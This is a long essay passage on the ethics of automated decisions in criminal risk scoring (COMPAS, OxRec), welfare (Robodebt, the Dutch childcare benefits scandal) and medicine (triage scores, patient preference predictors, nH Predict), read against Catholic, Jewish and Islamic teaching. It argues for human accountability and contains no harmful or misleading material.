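The tool flags 380 people, and 240 of them, or 63%, would not have reoffended. People who won't reoffend outnumber those who will by four to one, so wrongly flagging 30% of the larger group adds more people to the list than correctly flagging 70% of the smaller one. A judge who heard that the tool was "70% accurate" might easily assume that a flagged prisoner had a 70% chance of reoffending, when the true figure is 37%.

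But the tool has some predictive value. The flagged prisoners are almost four times as likely to reoffend as the others, fewer than 10% of whom do. These figures also don't show that a judge would do better without it. They don't even show that the 240 had repented, because some of them may never have been likely to reoffend.

Whether 240 mistakes are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. An extra appointment with a probation officer does little harm to someone who didn't need it, while another year in prison does a great deal.

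Better technology could also weaken this argument. A tool that was right 99% of the time in each group would flag 206 people, only eight of them wrongly. Anyone who objects to risk scores because 240 people were wrongly flagged should be much less worried by eight, but someone who thinks that each prisoner is owed a hearing by a person who could show him mercy would object just as much.

### The COMPAS dispute

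The best-known argument about risk scores concerned race. COMPAS, a commercial tool, scored defendants in Broward County, Florida, from their records and a questionnaire that didn't ask about race. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson et al., 2016), a ProPublica investigation, began with Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old who, with a friend, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter in the street, worth $80 together. COMPAS rated Borden, who is black, as high risk. It gave a low score to a white man with convictions for armed robbery who had shoplifted tools of about the same value. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and the man was in prison for another theft.

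ProPublica then compared the scores of more than 7,000 people with their later criminal records. Among black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled about 45% as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 48% of white defendants as low risk, against 28% of black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a score meant the same for both races, because black and white defendants who received it reoffended at similar rates.

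ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures could both be correct because the two measured fairness differently. ProPublica compared error rates between groups, while Northpointe compared how likely people with the same score were to reoffend. In 2016 and 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved that an imperfect tool generally can't satisfy both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates.

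The example of the 1,000 prisoners shows why. If the same tool, with the same error rates, is used on a second group of 1,000, of whom 400 will reoffend, it correctly flags 280 people and wrongly flags 180. A flagged person in this group has a 61% chance of reoffending, compared with 37% in the first. If the designers adjust the tool so that flagged people in both groups are equally likely to reoffend, the error rates will have to differ. Recorded reoffending rates may differ between the groups partly because police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods, so a court can't assume that those rates reflect behaviour alone.

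A court therefore has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept, and a more sophisticated program won't remove that choice. This is a good reason to want people to decide how to use a score, but it has little to do with repentance. Even if two groups reoffended at the same rate and the tool treated them equally by every measure, Luca's score would still be based on what other burglars had done.

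### OxRec in the Netherlands

*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), shows how a risk score can fail in ordinary use. Probation officers had to use algorithms when they advised prosecutors and courts on suspects and convicted people, for example on whether to require treatment or ban someone from a certain place. According to Security Management, they used one of these algorithms, OxRec, about 44,000 times a year.

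The inspectors found three faults in the software, and because of them OxRec had not produced a correct prediction since the service adopted it in 2018. Among other things, the program had swapped the formulas for prisoners and suspects. The inspectors estimated from computer simulations that a correct version would have put about 21% of people in a different risk category, usually a higher one. If that rate held for every use, about 9,000 people a year were in the wrong category. The 21% is for reoffending in general, and the figure for violent reoffending was 6%, according to the government's answers in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026).

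OxRec mostly underestimated risk, especially for drug users and people with severe mental illness. As a result, some of them may have received lighter conditions, and others may have missed treatment they needed. The inspectors did not examine how the errors affected the advice. If people did benefit, this was leniency but not mercy, since nobody had decided to spare them.

The inspectors also criticised OxRec's use of income and neighbourhood because it might lead to discrimination against people with a migration background. The government agreed that these factors correlate with reoffending and said that using them could be justified under strict conditions, according to Tweede Kamer. Many of the people affected would find it hard to change their income or neighbourhood.

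The inspectors complained that OxRec relied on old data from Swedish prisoners. Seena Fazel, the Oxford psychiatrist who led its development, disputed this, saying that his team had revised the model for the Dutch population and published the results (NL Times, 2026). Even if he is right, that wouldn't excuse the faults in the software.

The inspectors found no such faults in the three tools for sexual offences. But only STATIC-99R had been tested on Dutch offenders, with data from 1995 to 2002. The two that had not been, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, make more allowance for change in an offender.

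Officially, OxRec only supported the probation officers' judgment. The government's algorithm register on Overheid.nl states that a high score cannot establish that a particular person will reoffend, and that officers explain how their conclusion matches or departs from the score. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that, in practice, the probation service encouraged staff in some situations to adopt the result, and didn't explain OxRec well enough for them to know when to doubt it. An internal podcast told staff that their judgment without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin, which would give an officer who believed it little reason to overrule the score.

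The service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. A member of parliament asked whether the errors had led to wrong decisions. State Secretary Van Bruggen answered that nobody could find out, because probation advice always rests on a human judgment that no one can reconstruct afterwards (Tweede Kamer published the exchange in March). This answer is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks that human involvement makes a decision accountable. If officers did explain how they had used each score, their explanations should show at least some of what went wrong.

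### Judges predict too

A defender of risk scores can point out that judges have always made predictions. A judge who keeps Luca in prison because three-time burglars usually burgle again is treating him as a member of a group, and there is evidence from bail decisions that algorithms may predict more accurately than judges do. Officials can also define someone by his past without a computer. In the Probation Institute's *Probation Quarterly* (2026), Bradley Read explores how the files that parole boards read can shape a prisoner's identity and influence whether he gives up crime.

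Francis's argument should apply to that judge as well. Unlike the program, she can respond to something that nobody thought to put on the form. If Luca mentions the jewellery, she can ask when he returned it and whether he knew then that he would be applying for release. He may still deceive her, and she loses this advantage if she has four minutes for each case and never speaks to him.

Risk scores can also help people get out of prison. If a court would otherwise keep all 1,000 prisoners from the example inside as a precaution, the scores give it grounds to release 620, of whom 60 will reoffend. Real tools seem to be best at identifying low-risk people. Engineering Evil's *Concerns over accuracy of tools to predict risk of repeat offending* (2012) reports that a review of 73 samples, which Fazel also led, found that the tools did this with high accuracy, but that the reviewers rejected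 using them as the only basis for detention or release.

Little in Francis's argument counts against a court releasing people with low scores quickly and giving everyone else a hearing. The judge would then have more time for the prisoners who needed it. A bank might similarly approve loans automatically but send every proposed refusal to an officer.

### The limits of mercy in court

When a burgled woman forgives Luca, she gives up her own claim, but a judge who shows him mercy by releasing him puts his future neighbours at risk, and they have no say in it. If a judge released all 380 people the tool had flagged, 140 of them would reoffend.

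The religious traditions recognise this problem and restrict what a court may forgive. Leviticus 19:15 forbids judges to favour either the poor or the powerful. In the Talmud (Makkot 13b), Rabbi Akiva reasons that the heavenly court forgives a sinner who repents, but a human court does not forgive a person who has incurred the death penalty. Aquinas held that an ordinary judge can't waive a punishment that the law requires, and that a sovereign may do so only if the victim consents and the public doesn't suffer.

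Qur'an 5:34 exempts brigands from the prescribed punishment if they repent before the authorities overpower them. Jurists generally let victims keep their own claims against them. Some jurists explained this deadline by saying that a captured man may repent only out of fear.

These rules are strong evidence that religious judges could not always let a penitent go. They are a weaker defence of risk scores, because they mostly concern whether to impose a punishment that the law has fixed. Courts and parole boards often use risk scores where the law leaves a choice, such as whether Luca may finish his sentence at home, so a judge can show mercy there without defying the law. The same tractate of the Talmud teaches that an offender who has been flogged is "your brother" again, which suggests that he shouldn't face further penalties for an offence after his punishment.

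Partiality is a more serious difficulty, because judges who are allowed to show mercy may show more of it to people who remind them of their own sons. In a well-known hadith, a woman from a leading clan of Mecca was caught stealing, and her relatives sent one of Muhammad's favourites to plead for her. Muhammad refused and said that earlier nations had perished because they let off the nobles and punished the weak. A score at least applies the same weights to everyone, although COMPAS and OxRec show that those weights can still disadvantage some groups.

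The best reply is that a judge can be merciful without being arbitrary. She can write down that she is sending Luca home because his mother is dying, and then ask whether she would do the same for any other prisoner in his position. If she wouldn't, she is favouring him. A court could even use software to check for favouritism by comparing how often each judge makes such exceptions for prisoners from different backgrounds. None of the texts discussed here would forbid that, since the program would examine the judge's decisions, not make them.

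## The poor and automated welfare decisions

Courts apply risk scores to people accused or convicted of crimes. Welfare agencies use similar software on people who have only asked for help, and who often have no savings to fall back on if it makes a mistake. Catholic social teaching has two principles for judging such systems: subsidiarity and the preferential option for the poor.

### What the two principles require

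The *preferential option for the poor* means judging a social arrangement first by what it does to the poorest. "Option" here means a choice, not something optional. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo recalls John Paul II's teaching that this option must guide personal and social choices. He wants people to consider first the most vulnerable, including migrants and refugees.

Under this principle, a good average result is not enough. If a new benefits system pays 99 claimants sooner but wrongly refuses the hundredth, who is homeless and has no phone, the hundredth claimant's case comes first. The old system may have treated homeless people even worse, though, so that refusal alone doesn't settle whether the new one is acceptable. The principle concerns what happens to the poor, whoever decides, so by itself it supports an objection only to how well a machine performs. A machine that served the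 poor better than officials did would satisfy it.

*Subsidiarity* is more about who decides. Leo defines it as the principle that higher authorities should not supplant individuals, families, local communities and intermediary organisations such as associations and volunteer groups. People should make decisions "at the closest level possible to the persons involved", so that those affected can take part. The state still shouldn't withdraw, since smaller groups often need its support. In digital matters, Leo thinks the highest level is usually the large technology companies, because they set the conditions of access. He wants independent checks on them, openness about their algorithms and ways for people to seek redress.

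The farmworkers' confederation that helped Josélia de Brito get her pension is an intermediary organisation of this kind. She happened to know someone there, but subsidiarity suggests giving such groups a regular role in helping claimants and challenging refusals. It doesn't show that a local clerk must decide each claim, since a clerk who applies a national rulebook to a stranger may be little closer to the claimant than an app is.

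### Checking need in Jewish and Islamic law

Jewish and Islamic law have long had rules about who may receive charity and how much proof to ask for. A computer could apply one of the Mishnah's rules as well as a person could. The rule bars anyone who has 200 zuz (silver coins) from taking the produce that farmers must leave for the poor, but someone with 199 may take it, even if a thousand people offer him some at once.

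The Mishnah requires two people to collect for the communal charity fund but three to distribute it, which involves deciding how much each person needs. The Talmud explains that distribution resembles judging a monetary case. This rule is probably the nearest Jewish law comes to requiring human judgment in welfare. The Talmud also records a debate about when to check a stranger's story. Under the later codes, a request for clothing is investigated, but anyone who asks for food is fed without checking because a hungry person can't wait for the result.

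*Zakat* is the annual alms that Muslims whose wealth exceeds a minimum must give, and Qur'an 9:60 lists who may receive it. When two sturdy men asked Muhammad for a share, he warned them that it was not for the rich or for those able to earn, but offered it to them if they wished. Many jurists inferred that an administrator may accept a stranger's word that he is poor, though a man known to have been rich must show evidence that he has lost his money.

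Neither tradition forbids checks, and these rules don't specify who must do them. But the rules do limit when a poor person can be asked for proof, and the designers of Australia's Robodebt scheme were not careful about this.

### Leo's argument about access to services

Leo's warning about full delegation and his demand for an appeal, which both applied to Marta's loan, belong to a longer argument in paragraphs 102–105 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. It runs roughly as follows:

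1. Institutions risk fully delegating decisions about jobs, credit and public services to systems that know nothing of compassion.
2. The systems appear neutral, but what they measure and what they ignore reflect their designers' choices.
3. When such a system excludes someone, its apparent neutrality makes the exclusion hard to challenge, and no one takes political responsibility for it.
4. If a system excludes people without appeal, using it well can't make it acceptable.
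5. It must therefore be clear at every stage who has to answer for the decision.

Leo concedes that a machine can simulate empathy for the people it excludes, so his objection rests more on the loss of political responsibility. He describes compassion, mercy and forgiveness as "real political actions". When a minister waives the debts of flood victims, for example, she uses public authority and has to defend her choice to other taxpayers, which a program that wrote kind refusal letters would not do.

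The claim about neutrality is less specific to computers, since a printed table of benefit rates also looks neutral while reflecting someone's choices. The claim that injustice then "goes unnoticed" is doubtful too. In Australia, people noticed the injustice within months, but the government continued anyway.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A royal commission reported on it in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

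The Department of Human Services had compared benefit claims with tax records for years. When they didn't match, an officer would check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years. People received automated requests to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the program spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had reported, often the whole year. It then treated any resulting excess as undeclared income, calculated a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

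Suppose Tess was out of work and on benefits from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. In January she found a job, stopped claiming and earned $26,000 by the end of June.

| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnights | 13 | 13 |
| Actual income per fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| On benefits? | Yes | No |

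Tess honestly reported no income in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, but the program treats her as having earned $1,000 in every one. Under a simplified rule that cuts her benefit by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $200 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid $400 each time. The program therefore calculates a debt of $5,200, or $5,720 with the penalty, although she owes nothing. The average also understates her income in the second half of the year, but this doesn't reduce the debt because she wasn't claiming then. If her employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the program would have calculated no debt.

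Tess's case is not unusual. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who analysed the data for the commission, found that almost no benefit recipients with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. In an Austaxpolicy article, he adds that averaging is particularly unreliable for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

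People could avoid a false debt by proving what they had earned, sometimes five years earlier. But the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had closed. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some letters went to old addresses, and the people they were meant for first heard of the debt from a debt collector. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

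The scheme produced 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people (Carney 2026, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*). The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation. The royal commission also described people driven to despair by the demands, and news outlets at the time reported a young man's suicide.

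The commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts and notifying people during the online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). But many people did examine the scheme. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging income might be inconsistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. When tribunal members later set aside debts for lack of proof, the department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. In 2018 an outside law firm wrote a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and officials never had it finalised. The government kept raising debts on averages alone until November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case.

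The Commonwealth Ombudsman had also investigated in 2017 and concluded that the system followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled that investigation, and that another, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the original proposal for cabinet. It cleared the other four people referred by the royal commission.

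Robodebt therefore had a route of appeal, an independent watchdog and ministers who defended it in public. Formally, this was much of what Leo asks for. A claimant who won an appeal got her own debt corrected, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme had to act on the reason she won.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays working parents an allowance in advance and settles the exact amount later. During the 2010s, it wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters, often over small errors such as sending documents late (DutchNews.nl, 2023). *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, describes what happened. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

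The worst harm came from an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000, of which the state pays €9,000 and she must pay €1,000. If she could document only €500 of her share, under a proportionate rule she would repay a few hundred euros, but the tax office could demand the whole €9,000. Over several years and several children, the debts became enormous. Van Nispen (2024), the chair of a second inquiry, presented its report in a speech that quoted a mother whom the tax office had told by letter to repay €125,000.

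The tax office used a model to help choose whom to investigate. The model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation of why a particular family had scored highly. Other families came under suspicion without the model. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised officials for stopping the allowances of 232 families because they suspected the childcare agency these families used.

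Many parents were ruined, and hundreds of children were taken from their homes as a result, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

Parents who went to court usually lost, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The second inquiry's report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht*, concluded that in a hardened political climate all three branches of the state had been blind to people and to the law. Even if an official, a minister and a judge had each considered the mother's case, she would still have had to repay everything under the rule.

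### Automation and harsh policy

To separate the two causes, one can ask which harms would have remained if officials had done the same work by hand.

Australia would still have raised false debts without automation. In the pilot and manual version that preceded the online system, staff also used the tax figures to raise debts against people who didn't reply. Averaging and the reversed burden of proof were policies that clerks could carry out with a calculator. The royal commission connected them to a habit of treating people on benefits as a drag on the economy, even though the evidence it received showed that welfare fraud was minuscule. Carney cites an article by Paul Henman whose subtitle says that Robodebt "was not a techno-failure".

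Automation made the harm much larger. At its peak, the system sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files officers had once reviewed in a year. Automation also removed the officer who might have called Tess's employer and learned that she had started in January. The government had counted on the saving from removing officers when it approved the scheme, so the automation and the harsh policy were not entirely separate decisions.

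In the Netherlands, policy probably caused most of the damage. The all-or-nothing rule would have ruined a family whether a computer or an anonymous tip had flagged them. The risk model affected which families officials investigated, and the use of nationality made that selection discriminatory. NL Times also reports that digitisation and budget cuts reduced the help available to people who struggled with forms, so some were more likely to make the mistakes that the tax office then punished.

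The Dutch scandal is weak evidence for the objection from standing, although critics of algorithms often cite it, because human beings made the rule, enforced it and upheld it in court. The rule directly violates the preferential option for the poor, since it imposed the heaviest losses on families who couldn't absorb them. Robodebt fits the objection from standing better, since in most cases nobody had judged whether the person owed anything before the demand went out. But if parliament had legalised averaging and an official had signed every letter, Tess would still have received an unjust bill.

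### A program that assessors cannot overrule

Australia has since automated another welfare decision. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, describes it in The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* (2026). An assessor meets an older person who needs care and enters the findings into a program, which calculates the person's support package. The assessor can't change the result. Reviewers, even at the tribunal, can only order a new assessment and have the program decide again. Chaney adds that the agency that runs disability support was planning a similar system.

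This reverses decision support, because the assessor supplies the information and the program decides. The decision is delegated even though the older person has talked to a sympathetic assessor for an hour. A new assessment can correct wrong data, such as a fall the first assessor forgot to record. But suppose a man with dementia wanders at night, his wife can't sleep, and the program gives this no weight. A second assessor can describe the problem accurately and get the same answer. The couple can appeal, but no one they can reach has the power to accept their argument.

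The government can reply that a fixed formula treats people alike, whereas an assessor with discretion might give more to families who argue well. The worry about assessors is fair, but the case for a formula would be easier to accept if reviewers could correct the formula's mistakes.

Chaney does not oppose automation and thinks few people mind when a computer calculates the rebate for a visit to the doctor, but she wants a human to have the power to override decisions that are complex and have serious effects. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended a clear path to review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, published algorithms and a body to audit them. It also wanted more face-to-face help for vulnerable people. In its *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted all the recommendations,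 at least in principle. Chaney complained in April 2026 that the government had still not introduced a legal framework for automation or set up the auditing body.

### Biased officials and unclaimed benefits

Caseworkers can also treat poor people badly. The second Dutch inquiry opened amid accusations that officials had deliberately targeted ethnic minorities, and a claimant with a foreign accent may reasonably prefer to apply through a form, where the accent can't affect the decision. Local decisions carry risks too. In a small town, the official who knows a family's circumstances may also know about its quarrels, and some people would rather disclose their destitution through an app than to a neighbour.

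The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* says that AI could help organisations "counter discrimination and marginalization" and find people in need. In the next paragraph, it warns that AI could entrench discrimination and create new forms of poverty. It doesn't explain how to tell helpful uses from harmful ones, but the preferential option for the poor suggests checking whether the poorest end up with more or less.

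Governments can use the same kind of records to find people they owe money. Belgium, for example, compares official databases and gives most eligible households a reduced energy tariff without an application. Australia could have searched its tax data for people whose wages had collapsed but who had never claimed a benefit. Someone like de Brito, who can't read, would gain a great deal from a system that didn't require her to fill in a form.

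The preferential option also gives a reason to automate payments more readily than refusals, because a mistaken refusal can leave someone without food, while a mistaken payment costs the treasury a little. But money paid in error is no longer available for other poor people.

Quick payments can also turn into debts. The Dutch tax office got the allowance to parents promptly by paying first and checking later, then ruined the families when it asked for the money back. A government that automates payments to help the poor would therefore need to limit what it can reclaim and have an official look at the family's circumstances before asking for repayment.

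## Treatment, triage and end-of-life decisions

In paragraph 74 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican bans delegating treatment decisions to AI and allows no exceptions. However, some medical devices already treat patients without anyone first approving the treatment.

### What the Vatican permits and forbids

In paragraphs 71–76, the Vatican welcomes AI that assists with diagnosis, offers new treatments or brings good care to isolated people. It objects to AI that replaces the relationship between patients and their carers, because illness is often lonely and a machine could make it lonelier. It also fears a "medicine for the rich", in which wealthy people get personalised prevention while others struggle to get basic care.

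The argument for the rule on treatment is short:

1. Health professionals are responsible for their patients' well-being and for decisions that affect their lives.
2. This responsibility requires them to use all their skill and intelligence to choose well.
3. Someone who leaves the choice to a machine has not made it.
4. Therefore decisions about treatment "must always remain with the human person".

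The third step is implicit in the text. A supporter of automation would start from the second, since a doctor using all her intelligence might conclude that a program chooses doses better than she does. The rule also doesn't specify which human must decide. "The human person" could be the patient, so a woman with diabetes who calculates her own insulin dose complies with it.

Paragraph 75 rejects using AI to choose who gets treatment "based predominantly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency". The objection is to the standard, so it also applies to a hospital accountant who makes the choice that way without AI. The word "predominantly" allows cost to be considered, provided that the savings don't disadvantage the most fragile patients.

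In November 2025 the Pontifical Academy for Life and the International Federation of Catholic Medical Associations held a congress in Rome on AI and planned to end it with a final document, according to the Vatican's *AI and Medicine, the challenge of Human Dignity* (2025). In *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2025), Leo XIV told the participants that human relationships are "irreplaceable" in health care and that devices must never detract from the relationship between patients and those who treat them. He gave the people responsible for medical AI the same duty to guard life as doctors and nurses, but did not repeat the ban on delegation.

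Protecting that relationship doesn't always require a human decision. A cancer patient may never meet the specialist who calculates the angles and doses of her radiotherapy, so a program could take over the calculation without reducing her human contact. If this gave her own doctor more time to talk to her, Leo's argument would even support the change, though paragraph 74 might still forbid it.

### The duty to find the best doctor

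In Jewish law, saving a life overrides nearly every other commandment. Joseph Karo's *Shulchan Arukh* says that a doctor who withholds treatment sheds blood. It also says that nobody should practise medicine unless he is an expert and no one better is available, because otherwise he too sheds blood (*Yoreh De'ah* 336:1).

Karo meant a better human doctor, but his rule exists to protect the patient's life. A doctor who ignored a program he knew to be far more reliable than himself would endanger that life in the same way.

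The Talmud doesn't always defer to experts, though. If a sick man says he needs to eat on Yom Kippur, a fast day, and his doctor disagrees, others must feed him, because "the heart knows its own bitterness" (Yoma 83a). If the doctor says he must eat and the man disagrees, they follow the doctor. In both cases, they act on the opinion that protects his life. By analogy, a hospital should investigate when either the doctor or the software suspects a heart attack. This principle is less helpful when both possible treatments are dangerous.

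Islamic sources also favour the more skilled practitioner. In a report in Malik's *Muwatta*, an eighth-century collection, two men come to treat a wound and Muhammad asks which of them is the better doctor. The fourteenth-century jurist Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya inferred that people should look for the most skilled person in any craft. Jurists count preserving life among the main aims of Islamic law, and a well-known maxim forbids causing harm.

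Liability rules could add some pressure to use machines. According to another hadith, anyone who practises medicine without being known for it must pay for the harm he does. Ibn Qayyim held that a competent doctor who has permission, and does what his craft requires, owes nothing even if the patient dies. Once competent doctors routinely use software to check for dangerous combinations of drugs, a doctor who doesn't may no longer be doing what the craft requires.

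These are strong reasons to consult a good machine, but a doctor can consult it and still make the decision. They conflict with the Catholic rule only if patients do better when nobody can overrule the machine. Some trials of diagnostic AI suggest that this can happen, and a doctor could then be unable to follow both Karo's principle and paragraph 74.

### The last ventilator

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients, Ines and Karim, who will both die without it. Ines has a SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score of 8 and Karim has 11. SOFA rates problems in each of six organ systems, including the lungs, liver and kidneys, from 0 to 4, and a higher total means a sicker patient. During the Covid pandemic, many American triage plans used SOFA to help rank patients in case ventilators ran out. Under a plan that favoured the lower score, Ines would get the ventilator.

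Paragraph 75 doesn't clearly forbid this. Choosing the patient who is more likely to survive is efficient, but it also directs treatment where it will do the most good. In a March 2020 note, the Pontifical Academy for Life accepted choices based on patients' needs and on how much the treatment would help them. It rejected ranking patients by the value of their lives or using age as the only, automatic criterion.

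A score that counted Karim's future earnings would therefore be unacceptable, whoever used it. Counting each patient's expected years of life is harder to assess. It measures a real benefit but usually favours the young and healthy over the most fragile.

SOFA also predicted survival poorly. Robert Raschke and colleagues (2021) applied it to 675 Covid patients on ventilators. In random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, SOFA ranked the one who died as sicker only about 59% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and age alone achieved 66%. Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues (2021) found that SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients, which could have given some of them lower priority for treatment.

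The difference between Ines's and Karim's scores is therefore weak grounds for letting him die, but this objection is about the score's accuracy, and a more accurate score could answer it. Even then, a person might notice something the score missed. Karim's total may be high because of an old kidney disease that has little to do with his chances on the ventilator. A triage officer who could act on this, rather than only read out the ranking, would be judging his case.

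Some religious rules would limit the use of even a perfect triage score. Moshe Feinstein, a leading American Orthodox Jewish authority who died in 1986, let doctors give priority to the patient they expected to cure, but ruled that they may not remove a patient from intensive care to make room for someone with better prospects. An Islamic maxim similarly holds that people may not remove one harm by causing an equal one. A program that rescored every patient each hour and moved ventilators accordingly might save more lives, but it would break Feinstein's rule whenever it disconnected a patient who still needed one, as would a committee of doctors that did the same.

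### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

Ruth, who is 74, has been unconscious since a stroke and left no written instructions. Her doctors ask her daughter whether Ruth would want to stay on a ventilator. Ruth's choice may differ from the one her daughter would make for her.

Relatives often misjudge what treatment a patient would want. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and the people who would decide for them guessed their answers. The guesses were right 68% of the time. Written instructions may not help much. In a trial by Peter Ditto and colleagues (2001), older patients wrote down their wishes, and some discussed them with the person they had chosen to decide for them, but neither step made the guesses more accurate.

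Some bioethicists have therefore proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a program that would infer Ruth's wishes from what similar people say they want. Early evidence suggests it could be as accurate as relatives. William Smucker and colleagues (2000) found that assuming each patient wanted what most patients wanted was as accurate as asking the patient's chosen surrogate. Shalowitz and colleagues (2007) tested the single rule that people want treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule and the relatives were each right about 78% of the time.

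Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) suggested training a language model on a patient's own emails and other writing. This might be more accurate, but they did not test it. The older studies also compared guesses with people's answers about hypothetical illnesses, and people may change their minds when they fall ill.

Catholic tradition gives Ruth's daughter a reason to look at the prediction. Pius XII told anaesthetists in 1957 that a family's rights generally depend on what the unconscious adult would presumably want. But the Church leaves the decision to whoever is legally entitled to act for the patient, and it doesn't treat the patient's wishes as the only consideration. For example, even if the prediction that Ruth would want a lethal injection were certain, it would not justify giving her one.

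A patient's wishes have other limits in Jewish and Islamic law. Many Orthodox authorities hold that people don't own their lives and can't simply give them up, although Feinstein let doctors withhold unwanted treatment that would only prolong a dying patient's suffering. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy ruled in 1992 that a guardian consents for a patient who can't, but may not refuse treatment if the refusal would clearly harm the patient. Even a correct prediction that Ruth would refuse treatment might therefore not be enough to let her daughter refuse it for her.

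Suppose the program gives an 80% chance that Ruth would want to come off the ventilator. If her daughter knows that Ruth changed her mind about such things after her brother recovered from a stroke, the daughter has good reason to disagree. If she has only a vague feeling, she should probably give the prediction more weight. The prediction may also comfort her. David Wendler and Annette Rid (2011) found that at least a third of people who made treatment decisions for others suffered emotionally, often for months. The program could relieve some of that burden without taking the decision away from her.

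### An algorithm accused of cutting off care

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, which alleges that an algorithm called nH Predict ended his cover. The tool compares a patient with about six million others to project how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Wendell Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry.

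UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. But the news site STAT reported that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the projection. For a projected stay of 20 days, that allows a difference of less than five hours either way. The original complaint alleged that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. In their *Amended Complaint* (2024), the families also allege that the insurer avoided paying professionals to review each claim individually.

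The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 would be untested. News stories and social media posts often report the 90% figure as nH Predict's error rate, but people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true rate could be much lower.

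High reversal rates are also common across this kind of insurance. Potter notes that private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023 and that more than 80% of the refusals patients appealed were overturned. Those figures cover the whole industry, including decisions that did not involve nH Predict. The allegation is still serious, because an insurer that expects almost nobody to appeal has little reason to correct its mistakes.

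No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed four counts, including negligence and bad faith, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules* (2025). He let the claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith continue, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The families say the insurer told members in its own documents that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions. If they are right, the members had a contractual claim to human judgment that does not depend on theological views of algorithms.

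On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce a wide range of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents should help show whether the company designed the nH Predict tool to replace doctors' judgment, one of the topics listed in HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026). The case was still going on in late September, when Humana also faced a class action over the tool.

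Cigna is fighting a different lawsuit, which alleges that its doctors used a system called PxDx to refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. If this is true, doctors formally made every decision but had too little time to judge each patient's case.

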